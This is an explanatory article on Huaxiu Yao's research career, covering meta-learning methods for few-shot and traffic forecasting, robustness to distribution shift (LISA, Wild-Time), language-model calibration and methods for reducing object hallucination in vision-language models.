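# Huaxiu Yao: career and research, from a Penn State doctorate to a professorship at UNC Chapel Hill

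## Doctoral work at Penn State: traffic forecasting and learning from few examples (to 2021)

Huaxiu Yao is a machine learning researcher and an assistant professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill (UNC). Yao received a doctorate from Pennsylvania State University in 2021, worked as a postdoctoral scholar with Chelsea Finn at Stanford University, and joined UNC in 2023. According to Yao's homepage, the UNC position is a tenure-track joint appointment in computer science and the School of Data Science and Society, and Yao is also an adjunct in biostatistics. Yao's early research dealt with city data, including forecasts of taxi demand, and has since moved to the reliability of large AI models and to AI agents that keep learning after deployment.

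### Basic concepts

A machine learning model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to reduce the loss, which measures the model's error on examples whose correct answers, or labels, are known. A *task* is one learning problem with its own data, such as telling five bird species apart or forecasting taxi demand in one city. *Few-shot learning* means learning a new task from a handful of labelled examples. In a "5-way 1-shot" test, the model gets one labelled picture from each of five classes and must then sort new pictures into those classes. Random guessing would score about 20%.

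*Meta-learning* is training on many tasks so that a model learns a new task quickly from little data. Yao's doctoral research came to focus on it, and Yao returned to it in 2026 with AI agents. Its success depends on how closely a new task resembles the training tasks, so it can be affected by *distribution shift*, a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. An example is training a taxi model on weekdays in New York and using it on a weekend in Boston. Much of Yao's later work is on *foundation models*, which are large models trained on broad data and then adapted to many uses.

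*Mixup*, which Zhang and three co-authors introduced in *mixup* (2017), makes a new training example by taking a weighted average of two examples and of their labels. For example, a blend of 70% of a sparrow picture and 30% of a gull picture is labeled 70% sparrow and 30% gull. The technique pushes a model's output to change almost linearly between training examples, and its inventors argued that this makes predictions less erratic outside those examples.

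Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, gave the meta-learning procedure on which Yao built, known as MAML. Its product is a set of starting weights, $\theta$, from which a few steps of ordinary training on a new task go a long way. Each training task $i$ has two sets of examples, a support set for adapting the model and a query set for testing the adapted model. The first formula adapts the shared start to one task:

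$$\theta'_i = \theta - \alpha \nabla_\theta L_i^{\text{support}}(\theta)$$

$L_i$ is the loss on task $i$, the gradient $\nabla_\theta L_i$ points in the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The second formula updates the shared start across tasks:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i^{\text{query}}(\theta'_i)$$

The second formula uses the loss after adaptation, so a good starting point is one that trains well, even if it performs badly before adaptation.

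Suppose the model has a single weight, and each task's loss is the squared distance between that weight and the task's ideal value, 1 for task A and 3 for task B. (For simplicity, support and query sets give the same loss.) The shared start is $\theta = 0$, with $\alpha = 0.25$. The gradients are −2 for A and −6 for B, so adaptation moves the weight to 0.5 for A and 1.5 for B, leaving losses of 0.25 and 2.25. Any change in $\theta$ moves each adapted weight half as far, so the gradients of these losses with respect to $\theta$ are −0.5 and −1.5. They add up to −2, so with $\beta = 0.5$ the shared start moves from 0 to 1. Further rounds move it towards 2, midway between the tasks, from which one step of adaptation covers half the distance to either ideal value.

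### From taxi requests to borrowed knowledge

Zhenhui (Jessie) Li advised Yao's doctorate, and Yao also visited Eric Xing's SAILING Lab at Carnegie Mellon University, according to Yao's UNC faculty biography. Yao's homepage lists a 2020 Ph.D. Award for Research Excellence from Penn State's College of Information Sciences and Technology. Early papers with Li dealt with city data. Yao co-authored a 2017 paper on inferring crime rates and *IntelliLight* (2018), on controlling traffic lights with reinforcement learning.

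Yao's work on taxi demand dates from an internship at Didi Chuxing, a Chinese ride-hailing company. In *Deep Multi-View Spatial-Temporal Network for Taxi Demand Prediction*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2018) tried to predict how many requests each part of Guangzhou would produce in the next half hour. They divided the city into a 20 by 20 grid of squares, each 0.7 km on a side, and used data on about 300,000 requests a day from February 1 to March 26, 2017. They trained their model on the first 47 days and tested it on the last seven.

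Earlier neural networks for traffic had modelled either space or time, while the new one, DMVST-Net, modelled both. For each square, a convolutional network, which picks out local patterns in images, treated demand in the surrounding block of 9 by 9 squares as a small picture. An LSTM, a network that carries a memory along a sequence, then took in eight such pictures, covering four hours, together with weather, holidays and recent averages. A third component handled distant places with similar demand, such as two residential districts with a morning rush. The researchers linked squares in a graph by the similarity of their weekly demand curves, turned each square's place in the graph into a short list of numbers, and fed those numbers into the final prediction.

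Yao and colleagues compared DMVST-Net with older statistical methods and other machine learning models. The second error measure below is in requests and gives more weight to large errors.

| Method | Mean percentage error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average for the same time of day | 25.1% | 12.17 |
| ARIMA, a classical time-series model | 22.2% | 11.93 |
| Ridge regression | 20.6% | 10.22 |
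| ST-ResNet, a convolutional network over the whole city | 19.7% | 10.30 |
| XGBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 19.5% | 10.01 |
| Plain four-layer neural network | 18.4% | 10.61 |
| DMVST-Net | 16.2% | 9.64 |

The LSTM and its context data accounted for much of the accuracy, with an error of 17.2% on their own. Adding the convolutional network brought the error down to 16.4%, and adding the graph reduced it slightly further. Using a larger picture, of 13 by 13 squares, raised the error by more than 3% in relative terms, apparently because distant squares with little connection to the target blurred the useful signal. The test covered one week in one city and left out cases with fewer than ten requests, so the figures apply to busy districts.

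DMVST-Net also needed weeks of dense records, and some cities had released only a few days of data. In *Learning from Multiple Cities*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained a network of the same kind from scratch on a single day of Chicago taxi data. Its root mean square error for pick-ups was 11.14, compared with 2.83 for averaging past demand at the same hour.

One remedy was to train first on a city with plenty of data and then continue on Chicago. The error depended heavily on the first city. It was 2.72 starting from Porto and 2.88 from New York, but 4.13 from Washington, which was worse than the simple average. The researchers therefore treated each city as a task and used MAML to find starting weights from all three source cities. They then adapted these weights to Chicago and Boston, using one, three or seven days of data.

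Their system, MetaST, added a memory of daily demand patterns. The researchers sorted the regions of the source cities into four groups by their average 24-hour demand curve, and the memory held a learned list of eight numbers for each group. In a new city, the network compared a region's recent demand with the four lists, averaged them weighted by similarity, and used the result as an additional input to the forecast. Adapting to the new city changed the network's weights but not the memory, because the researchers assumed that a university district, for example, has much the same daily pattern everywhere. A few days of data, which might include a holiday, would be too little to learn that pattern from scratch.

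With one day of Chicago data, most of the improvement in predicting pick-ups came simply from using data from other cities. Training on the pooled source cities and then on Chicago cut the error to 2.31, while MAML cut it to 2.13 and MetaST to 2.06. For Boston, the errors were 9.90, 8.13 and 7.48. Across all the taxi and bicycle tests, MetaST improved on MAML by an average of 5.0%. With seven days of Chicago data, the three methods' errors were closer, at 1.69, 1.61 and 1.57. This fits the purpose of the system, since data from other cities help most where local data are scarcest.

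Yao and colleagues ran the same comparison on the acidity of surface water in six areas of the United States, using records from 1966 to 2017. MetaST again performed best, with an average improvement of 7.7% over MAML. But MAML was in most cases only slightly better than pooling the data. The researchers suspected that the source areas were too alike for a specially trained starting point to make much difference.

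### Repairing the shared start

Tasks can also differ too much for one shared start to suit them all. If the ideal values in the one-weight example are changed to 1 and 21, the shared start settles at 11, and one step of adaptation still leaves each task five units from its goal. *Hierarchically Structured Meta-learning* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2019) addressed this problem. Yao did part of the work during an internship at Tencent AI Lab. Some earlier methods had adjusted the start separately for every task, but similar tasks then shared less with each other. The new method, HSML, adjusted the start for each cluster of similar tasks.

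First, HSML turns a task into a vector, a list of numbers $g_i$. A small network encodes each labelled example in the task, and the average of the codes stands for the whole. HSML then compares this vector with a set of cluster centres $c_k$, which it learns during training:

$$p_{ik} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert g_i - c_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)}{\sum_{m} \exp(-\lVert g_i - c_m\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2)}$$

The closer a task lies to a centre, the larger its share $p_{ik}$ in that cluster. The parameter $\sigma$ controls how sharply the share falls with distance. A task can belong partly to several clusters, which reflects real overlap between tasks and keeps the calculation smooth enough for gradient descent. The clusters form layers, with four in the first, two in the second and one at the top, so that related clusters can also share knowledge.

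From the task's vector and its position in the clusters, a final small network computes a gate $o_i$, one number between 0 and 1 for every starting weight. HSML multiplies the two, entry by entry:

$$\theta_{0i} = \theta_0 \circ o_i$$

If the shared starting weights were (2, −1), a gate of (0.9, 0.1) for bird tasks would give (1.8, −0.1), while a gate of (0.2, 0.8) for texture tasks would give (0.4, −0.8). The model then adapts from the gated weights as in MAML. For settings where new kinds of task keep arriving, the researchers added a rule that creates more clusters whenever the average loss rises past a set multiple of its previous level.

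Yao and colleagues first tested HSML on fitting sine waves, straight lines, quadratics and cubics from five points each. Its mean squared error was 0.86, compared with 2.21 for MAML and 1.10 for the best competitor, MUMOMAML, which adjusts the model's starting parameters for each task. HSML grouped the curves more by shape than by formula. For example, it put a cubic that looked like a sine wave in the same cluster as the sine waves.

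For images, they assembled a benchmark from collections of birds, textures, aircraft and fungi. With one example of each of five classes, HSML's accuracy averaged 49.4% across the four collections, compared with 44.8% for MAML and 46.5% for MUMOMAML. With five examples per class, the averages were 62.4%, 57.8% and 59.4%. The largest gain over MAML was on aircraft, where accuracy rose from 66.2% to 73.5%. On fungi with one example per class, HSML's lead over the best competitor was under one percentage point, within the margin of error. Each collection mainly activated its own cluster, although the researchers had given HSML no labels identifying each task's collection.

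The benchmark suited the method because its tasks fell into four clear groups. On MiniImagenet, a standard test whose tasks have no such division, HSML did about as well as other methods of its type. The accompanying theory shows that some adjustment of the starting point gives a tighter bound on error than MAML's, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find that adjustment.

Even a good starting point can fit the training tasks too closely. *Improving Generalization in Meta-learning via Task Augmentation* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) addressed two ways this happens. The paper appeared at the ICML conference in 2021, after Yao's move to Stanford, but part of the work dates from Penn State. In memorization overfitting, the model solves the training tasks without using their support sets. If "sparrow" has the same label in every training task, the network can memorize that link, which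 is useless when a new task has new species. In learner overfitting, the model does use the support sets, but what it learns to do with them works only on the training tasks. Ordinary remedies such as penalties on large weights help little, because they also restrict the quick adaptation that meta-learning is meant to provide.

The paper's main method, MetaMix, applies mixup across the two halves of a task. After adapting the model to the support set, MetaMix blends support examples with query examples and uses the blend, in place of the query set alone, to update the shared start:

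$$X^{\text{mix}} = \lambda X^{\text{support}} + (1-\lambda) X^{\text{query}}, \qquad Y^{\text{mix}} = \lambda Y^{\text{support}} + (1-\lambda) Y^{\text{query}}$$

$X$ is the inputs or their representation at a randomly chosen layer of the network, $Y$ is the labels, and $\lambda$ is a random weight between 0 and 1. Because part of each blended label comes from the support set, correct predictions depend more on that set and memorization helps less. The random blending also creates new examples on every pass, which helps counter learner overfitting. For classification, the researchers added Channel Shuffle, which replaces some of the internal features of one class with those of another and keeps the original label.

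The mathematical analysis covers a two-layer network and a slightly simplified MetaMix. Mixing has nearly the same effect as adding a penalty $c\,\phi^\top \Sigma\, \phi$ to the loss, where $\phi$ are the weights adapted to the task, $\Sigma$ summarizes how strongly the network's internal features vary together, and $c$ depends on the distribution of $\lambda$. The penalty narrows the range of solutions, which tightens the bound on the gap between error on the training tasks and error on new ones. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) gives a related account of mixup in ordinary training, showing that it is equivalent to training on transformed examples with random noise added.

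Yao and colleagues tried MetaMix on 4,276 drug assays, where each task was to predict how strongly compounds act on one target protein. They used four groups of 100 held-out assays and scored predictions by their squared correlation with measured activity. Adding MetaMix to ANIL++, a stabilized relative of MAML, raised the score in the first group from 0.367 to 0.413, compared with 0.390 for pQSAR-max, the specialist method for these data. In the second group, ANIL++ with MetaMix scored 0.337 and pQSAR-max 0.335. MetaMix with the simpler ANIL scored below pQSAR-max in all four groups. Adapting to the support set improved performance on new assays more with MetaMix than without it, as one would expect if the model had come to rely on that set.

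On MiniImagenet with labels fixed across tasks, which encourages memorization, MetaMix and Channel Shuffle together raised MAML's 5-way 1-shot accuracy from 32.9% to 39.3%. MetaMix alone reached 38.5%. Mixing query examples only with each other reached 34.6%, and mixing support examples only with each other lowered accuracy to 24.4%, close to guessing. Most of the gain therefore came from mixing support examples with query examples. In the usual version of the benchmark, which reshuffles the labels for every task and so already discourages memorization, the two methods still helped, but less.

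## Postdoctoral work at Stanford: models that hold up when data change (2021 to 2023)

After the doctorate, Yao joined Chelsea Finn's IRIS Lab at Stanford. Finn is a co-inventor of MAML. Yao's main focus there widened from how a model can learn a new task to how it can keep working when the data for a familiar task change.

Yao described this program in a spring 2023 talk, "Embracing Change: Tackling In-the-Wild Shifts in Machine Learning", given at the University of Minnesota's *CS&E Colloquium*. An announcement by the University of Central Florida (2023) lists another session on April 13. The abstract has three strands. The first is training models that do not neglect groups with few examples. The second is using knowledge of how domains (the settings that data come from, such as one hospital) relate to one another. The third is adapting quickly to new tasks, the subject of Yao's doctoral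 work. Yao thus treated new tasks and changed data as two forms of the same problem, in which a model must handle something its training did not cover.

### From mixing examples to mixing tasks

*Meta-Learning with Fewer Tasks through Task Interpolation* (Yao, Zhang and Finn, 2021), presented at the ICLR conference in 2022, links this period to Yao's doctoral work. It addresses fields that have too few training tasks for meta-learning. In one test, on medical images, the training data had four classes, which yield only six different two-class tasks.

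The new method, MLTI, blends two tasks into a third, whereas MetaMix blended examples within a task. If the tasks have the same labels, MLTI averages both examples and labels, as mixup does. If they don't, it averages the features of a class from one task with those of a class from the other and treats the result as a new class. For example, a task on sparrows and gulls and a task on oaks and pines could yield a task on sparrow-oaks and gull-pines. The model is then trained to adapt to tasks that lie between the real ones.

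MLTI raised MAML's 5-way 1-shot accuracy from 38.3% to 41.6% on a version of MiniImagenet reduced to 12 training classes, while MetaMix reached 39.4%. As the researchers added training tasks, MLTI's advantage over plain training shrank on MiniImagenet but held steady on a collection of skin-disease images. A few months later, *Set-based Meta-Interpolation for Few-Task Meta-Learning* (2022) extended the idea by replacing a fixed averaging rule with a network that learns how to combine tasks.

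### LISA: choosing which examples to mix

A *spurious correlation* is a link between an input feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. The standard example is Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, which a model has to sort into waterbirds and landbirds. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show landbirds on land and only 56 show waterbirds on land, so a model can do well in training by using only the background.

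A model can fail this way and still have high average accuracy. With ordinary training, one model was 97.0% accurate on average but only 63.7% accurate in its worst group, where a group is one combination of label and background. Researchers therefore report *worst-group accuracy*.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Robustness via Selective Augmentation*, proposed a remedy called LISA. Many earlier methods added a penalty to the loss to make the model treat all domains alike. These penalties helped on some datasets and did harm on others. LISA leaves the model alone and changes the training examples, using the mixup formula:

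$$x_{\text{mix}} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda) x_j, \qquad y_{\text{mix}} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ its label and $\lambda$ the random mixing weight. Ordinary mixup pairs examples at random. At each training step, LISA picks one of two pairing rules:

- **Same label, different domain:** for example, a waterbird on water and a waterbird on land.
- **Same domain, different label:** for example, a waterbird on water and a landbird on water.

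To see why the choice matters, suppose that two numbers describe each picture. The first is 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird, and the second is 1 for water and 0 for land. The correct label equals the first number. With $\lambda = 0.7$, three pairs give these blends:

| Pair | Blend (bird, background) | Blended label | Prediction from background alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water, landbird on land | (0.7, 0.7) | 0.7 | 0.7 |
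| Waterbird on water, waterbird on land | (1, 0.7) | 1 | 0.7 |
| Waterbird on water, landbird on water | (0.7, 1) | 0.7 | 1 |

The first row is a pair that ordinary mixup might draw. A model that uses only the background gets it exactly right, so training on that pair doesn't correct the model. The other two rows follow LISA's rules, and the same model is off by 0.3 on both. A model that uses the bird is right on all three rows.

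The experiments are consistent with this. On Waterbirds, ordinary mixup had 56.2% accuracy in the worst group, lower than training without mixing, while LISA had 89.2%. GroupDRO, which gives more weight during training to whichever group has the highest error, did slightly better, at 90.6%. LISA had the best worst-group accuracy on the other three tests of this kind, which used colored digits, celebrity photographs (CelebA) and online comments to be classified as toxic or harmless (CivilComments).

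Some of LISA's gain comes from giving rare examples more influence. Nearly every waterbird in the training data is on water, so the same-label rule must repeatedly draw partners from the 56 on land. Giving rare groups more weight, with no mixing, reached 88.0% on Waterbirds. LISA beat that method by 1.2 percentage points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CivilComments and 6.0 on CelebA.

Yao and colleagues also ran five tests of LISA on domains absent from training. On tissue slides from a new hospital, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 77.1%, although results varied by more than six points between runs. On product reviews by new reviewers, the gain was under one point. In three of the five tests, LISA worked best when it mixed any two examples with the same label and ignored domains, so those results provide little evidence about the value of pairing across domains. A mathematical analysis of a simple linear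 classifier supports the method where the spurious correlation is strong and data are plentiful. LISA is hard to apply where few examples share a label, as in generating text or images.

### An independent test

A year later, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at MIT (2023) trained more than 10,000 models for *Change is Hard*, which compared 20 methods, including LISA, on 12 datasets. In their main comparison they withheld the labels that identify groups, because real users often lack them. Without those labels LISA has no domains to pair across, and its scores were identical to mixup's. Its worst-group accuracy averaged 60.0%, against 59.9% for ordinary training. The need for labels limits LISA's usefulness, but this comparison did not test its pairing rules.

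Yang and colleagues also compared the methods with group labels supplied. They chose each method's settings by its results on the test data, so the scores are best cases. The table compares the worst-group accuracies they reported with those reported by Yao and colleagues. The last method, DFR, trains a model normally and then retrains only its final layer on data balanced across groups.

| Method | Waterbirds, LISA paper | Waterbirds, MIT test | CivilComments, LISA paper | CivilComments, MIT test |
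|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 63.7% | 69.1% | 56.0% | 63.7% |
| More weight for rare groups | 88.0% | 86.9% | 69.2% | 72.5% |
| GroupDRO | 90.6% | 78.6% | 70.0% | 70.6% |
| LISA | 89.2% | 88.7% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| DFR | not tested | 91.0% | not tested | 69.6% |

LISA's own scores held up well, and it came second on Waterbirds and first on CivilComments. GroupDRO's score on Waterbirds fell by 12 points between the two studies, which suggests that rankings in this field depend heavily on how researchers set up each method. LISA did less well on CelebA, where it reached 86.5%, behind DFR at 90.4% and simple reweighting at 89.7%. On a set of chest X-rays from two hospitals, it scored 0% in the worst group, the same as ordinary training.

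The MIT study also found that the 20 methods mostly helped with two problems, spurious correlations and imbalance between classes. They gave almost no improvement when the test data had features that were absent from the training data. Using more images in *pre-training*, the broad first stage of training, often helped more. One image model, trained on Waterbirds in the ordinary way, had a worst-group accuracy of 51.2% after pre-training on 1.2 million images, 69.9% after 14 million, and 82.7% after 3.6 billion.

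### Wild-Time: training on the past, testing on the future

Waterbirds is an artificial test with neat groups, while much real change is gradual. Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Wild-Time*, a paper for the NeurIPS conference, built a benchmark from data with dates attached. It has five datasets and six tasks:

- **Yearbook portraits:** classify American high school students by gender. Training uses photographs from 1930 to 1970, and testing uses later ones, up to 2013.
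- **Satellite images:** identify which of 62 uses a piece of land has. Training covers 2002 to 2015, and testing covers 2016 and 2017.
- **Hospital records (two tasks):** predict whether a patient will return within 15 days, and whether a patient will die in hospital. Training covers 2008 to 2013, and testing covers the years from 2014.
- **News headlines:** sort HuffPost articles from 2012 to 2018 into 11 categories, with the split at 2015.
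- **Research papers:** assign preprints from 2007 to 2022 to one of 172 fields by their titles, again training on earlier years and testing on later ones.

To measure the effect of time, the researchers compared accuracy on held-out examples from the training years with accuracy on the later years. They tested 13 training methods. Some try to learn patterns that stay constant across domains, so the researchers created domains by cutting the timeline into overlapping windows. Other methods update the model period by period, and one averages the weights from several points in training. In the table below, the first two columns of numbers are for ordinary training.

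| Task | Training years | Later years | LISA, later years | Best method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearbook portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 83.7% | 84.3% |
| Satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 52.3% | 54.1% |
| Return to hospital | 73.0% | 61.3% | 56.9% | 66.4% |
| Death in hospital | 90.9% | 72.9% | 76.3% | 78.0% |
| News headlines | 79.4% | 70.4% | 70.0% | 71.2% |
| Research papers | 53.8% | 45.9% | 47.8% | 50.4% |

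(The figures for death in hospital are not accuracies. They give the chance that the model ranks a patient who died as at higher risk than one who survived, so guessing would score 50%.)

Performance fell on every task. The paper's abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the gaps in this table average about 11.5 percentage points. They range from 4 points for satellite images to more than 18 for yearbook portraits, where the test photographs span four decades of changing fashion.

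Yao and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently more robust to the passage of time than ordinary training. LISA, which they had published only months before, was better on three tasks and worse on three. Ordinary training did best on satellite images, and the best method varied across the other tasks. Updating the model period by period helped with research papers and hospital readmissions, probably because it favors the most recent data, but on satellite images it was about ten points less accurate than ordinary training.

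### First work on language models

In 2022 Yao led a workshop on pre-training at ICML and another on meta-learning at NeurIPS. That year Yao was also one of 50 authors of *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), a paper from a large Stanford project to test language models. The paper measured accuracy alongside qualities such as robustness and fairness, and it won an Outstanding Paper Award from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2024. Yao's name is in the part of the author list ordered alphabetically by first name, so its position doesn't show how much Yao contributed.

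In a smaller study the next year, *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested whether a chatbot can estimate how likely its answers are to be right. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Users could then check the doubtful answers and trust the rest. The study used models that companies had fine-tuned on human ratings of their answers. This training can make a model's internal probabilities overconfident, because it rewards the answers people prefer rather than accurate probabilities across the possible answers. Yao was the sixth of eight authors and Finn the seventh.

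The researchers compared two ways of measuring a model's confidence. In the first, they asked the model the same question ten times and took the share of the most common answer as its confidence. In the second, they asked the model to give a probability with its answer. One version of this required four guesses, with a probability for each. They borrowed this idea from psychological research in which people became less overconfident after considering alternatives.

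They scored both methods by calibration error, which sorts answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 90% confident in a batch of answers and 70% of them are right, the gap is 0.20. These are the errors for GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model:

| Questions | Repeated sampling | Stated probability, one guess | Stated probability, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
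| Trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| School science | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

ChatGPT and Claude 2 also did better with four stated guesses than with repeated sampling on all three sets. But Claude 1, when asked for a single guess, was worse calibrated on science questions when it stated a probability (0.265) than under repeated sampling (0.216). Having a model reason step by step before answering did not improve calibration.

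Even the better method left large errors on common misconceptions, where a warning would be most useful. Tian and colleagues tested only short factual questions, and left open whether the result would carry over to long answers or to problems that need reasoning. The models they used are now several generations old, so the 2023 figures are not a guide to current systems.

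## Professor at UNC Chapel Hill: a new lab and trustworthy foundation models (2023 to mid-2025)

At UNC, Yao turned from models that sort data or predict a number to foundation models that write free text. These can go wrong in more ways, such as by describing an object that isn't in a picture they were given.

On August 21, 2023, UNC's Department of Computer Science (2023) announced Yao's joint appointment and described the research as building "reliable and responsible" foundation models, with uses in fields such as healthcare, drug discovery and ecology. Yao and co-authors use that phrase for work on making foundation models accurate, robust, fair, private and safe.

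Six months later, Yao described the research differently in a talk at the AAAI conference. The summary of the talk, *Towards Reliable Learning in the Wild* (2024), focuses on generalization and adaptation, including LISA's selective mixing and Wild-Time, and does not mention foundation models. Yao gave the example of a hospital system that needs a whole engineering team to refresh its models, reduce racial bias and adapt to new hospitals with few patient records, and wanted to automate that work. Yao's first paper on hallucination had already appeared in October 2023, so the talk probably differed because it mostly summed up finished research.

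Both themes were part of a workshop on reliable and responsible foundation models that Yao led at the ICLR conference in May 2024. ICLR's workshop site listed questions including how to identify unreliable behavior, such as reliance on spurious features or hallucination, and how to find its causes. A workshop with the same title followed at ICML in 2025, and Yao and co-authors published a survey of the subject in 2026.

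Yao's lab is now called AIMING, which stands for "Adaptive Intelligence through Alignment, Interaction and Learning", according to its software page. Two early members, Yiyang Zhou and Peng Xia, led the papers described below. Zhou started as a remote intern and became Yao's doctoral student. Xia did part of the work on medical models at Monash University before joining UNC.

Yao worked repeatedly with several collaborators. Mohit Bansal of UNC and Linjun Zhang of Rutgers University worked on the first hallucination paper, and Zhang also co-authored two of the later methods. James Zou of Stanford worked on both medical projects described below, and Hongtu Zhu and Yun Li of UNC worked on the first, a benchmark called CARES. Cihang Xie of the University of California, Santa Cruz, helped organize the 2024 workshop and, according to Zhou's homepage, wrote a NeurIPS paper with Yao and Zhou that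 year.

### Objects that are not in the picture

A *vision-language model* takes images and text as input and answers in text. *Hallucination* is output that the input or the facts do not support. For example, a model might correctly describe a sandwich on a plate but add a fork that isn't in the photograph. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhou, Cui and colleagues, 2023) identified three conditions that make such errors more likely.

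One is co-occurrence. If training descriptions often mention grass and sky together, a model may mention sky when describing a picture that shows only grass. This is a spurious correlation, like the one between birds and backgrounds in Waterbirds. Zhou and colleagues measured the link between two objects by counting the descriptions that mention both, then dividing by the number that mention the first plus the number that mention the second. If 100 descriptions mention grass, 100 mention sky and 80 mention both, the score is 80/(100 + 100), or 0.4.

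Another is uncertainty. A vision-language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible token a probability. The researchers defined an object's uncertainty as $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of its token. A probability of 0.9 gives an uncertainty of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.2 gives about 1.6. Hallucinated objects mostly had high uncertainty.

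The last factor is an object's position in the description. Hallucinations cluster towards the end, possibly because each new word depends on the words before it, so early mistakes lead to later ones.

These findings are correlations, and the one for co-occurrence is weaker than it looks. The paper's formula adds up scores for only the hallucinated objects in a description, so a description with more of them automatically tends to score higher. Better evidence comes from the remedy, a second model called LURE that revises the first model's descriptions.

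To train LURE, Zhou and colleagues deliberately corrupted the correct descriptions of 5,000 images. They used GPT-3.5 to insert objects that would plausibly appear in the same scene, and replaced uncertain objects and objects near the end of a description with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". They trained a vision-language model to recover the correct description from the image and the corrupted text. When LURE is given a new description, it replaces doubtful objects with the same placeholder. The trained model then uses the image to fill in or remove each placeholder.

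The table shows the share of descriptions that contained at least one hallucinated object. The middle column gives the best result among five other methods, one of which had GPT-3.5 rewrite the description using a shorter one from another model.

| Model that wrote the description | Original | Best other method | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8% | 24.0% | 19.7% |
| LLaVA | 54.0% | 38.0% | 27.1% |
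| MMGPT | 56.6% | 26.7% | 22.2% |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 58.8% | 40.8% | 35.3% |
| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2% | 22.0% | 18.8% |
| InstructBLIP | 40.0% | 32.0% | 21.0% |

Human judges also ranked LURE's descriptions best on average for all six models. The extra training data alone doesn't explain the gain, because training MiniGPT-4 itself on those data raised its rate to 31.0%. Leaving out any one of the three factors made LURE worse, raising its rate from 19.7% to between 21.2% and 22.6%, but most of the improvement remained.

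The automatic measure covers only 80 kinds of object and does not penalize descriptions for leaving things out. LURE also depends on researchers identifying the right error patterns in advance. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) presents a method that instead trains a classifier to learn each model's error patterns.

### Training a model on its own answers

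LURE repairs text after a model has written it. Yao's group next tried to change the model itself through *preference optimization*, which trains a model on pairs of answers so that the preferred answer becomes more likely and the other less likely. They used a common version, direct preference optimization, which has this loss for each pair:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

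Here $x$ is the image and the question, $y_w$ is the preferred answer, and $y_l$ is the other answer. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model being trained gives an answer, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability from a frozen earlier copy. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight changes in probability get.

At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are zero, $\sigma$ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other, then with $\alpha = 1$, $\sigma$ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22.

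The pairs often come from human annotators or from a stronger model such as GPT-4. This is expensive, and the model being trained may learn little from rejecting another model's answer if it would hardly ever produce that answer itself. In *self-rewarding* methods, the model writes several answers and also judges them. *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2024) argued that this carries a special risk with images.

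They started with a score $R_T$, the probability that the model gives to a whole sentence, computed by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. That probability depends on both the image and patterns learned from text. If a description has already mentioned a plate, the word "fork" may be likely even when no fork is visible. A model that gives the image too little weight when writing also does so when scoring, and training on those scores can reinforce the error.

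The correction is an image-relevance score, $R_I$. It comes from CLIP, a separate model that turns images and sentences into lists of numbers, with similar lists for images and sentences that match. The combined score for a sentence $s$ is:

$$R(s) = \lambda R_I(s) + (1-\lambda) R_T(s)$$

The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.9, so the image counts for most of the score. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, a sentence about a fork that isn't in the image might score 0.6 for text and 0.2 for the image, while a sentence about a sandwich that is there might score 0.4 and 0.3. The fork sentence has the higher text score, but the sandwich sentence has the higher combined score, 0.31 compared with 0.24.

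The model builds its answers sentence by sentence. At each step it writes several candidates, scores them, and continues from both the best and the worst. The complete answers with the highest and lowest totals form a preference pair. Each round of training uses about 13,000 images with prompts, and the improved model then writes new answers for the next round. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5:

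| Rounds of training | Descriptions with a hallucinated object | Hallucinated share of all objects mentioned | Average over 12 test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8% | 14.9% | 66.6 |
| 1 | 26.6% | 7.2% | 71.0 |
| 2 | 23.0% | 6.1% | 71.7 |
| 3 | 21.0% | 6.0% | 72.1 |
| 4 | 19.0% | 5.9% | 72.2 |
| 5 | 18.3% | 5.4% | 72.4 |

The first round brought most of the gain. Shorter descriptions could explain a little of it, because their average length fell from 89 to 83 over three rounds. But the 13-billion-parameter version's descriptions grew longer, and the share with a hallucinated object still fell from 48.3% to 28.0%. The gain was much smaller on yes/no questions about whether an object is present, where the smaller model's accuracy rose from 85.9% to 87.0%.

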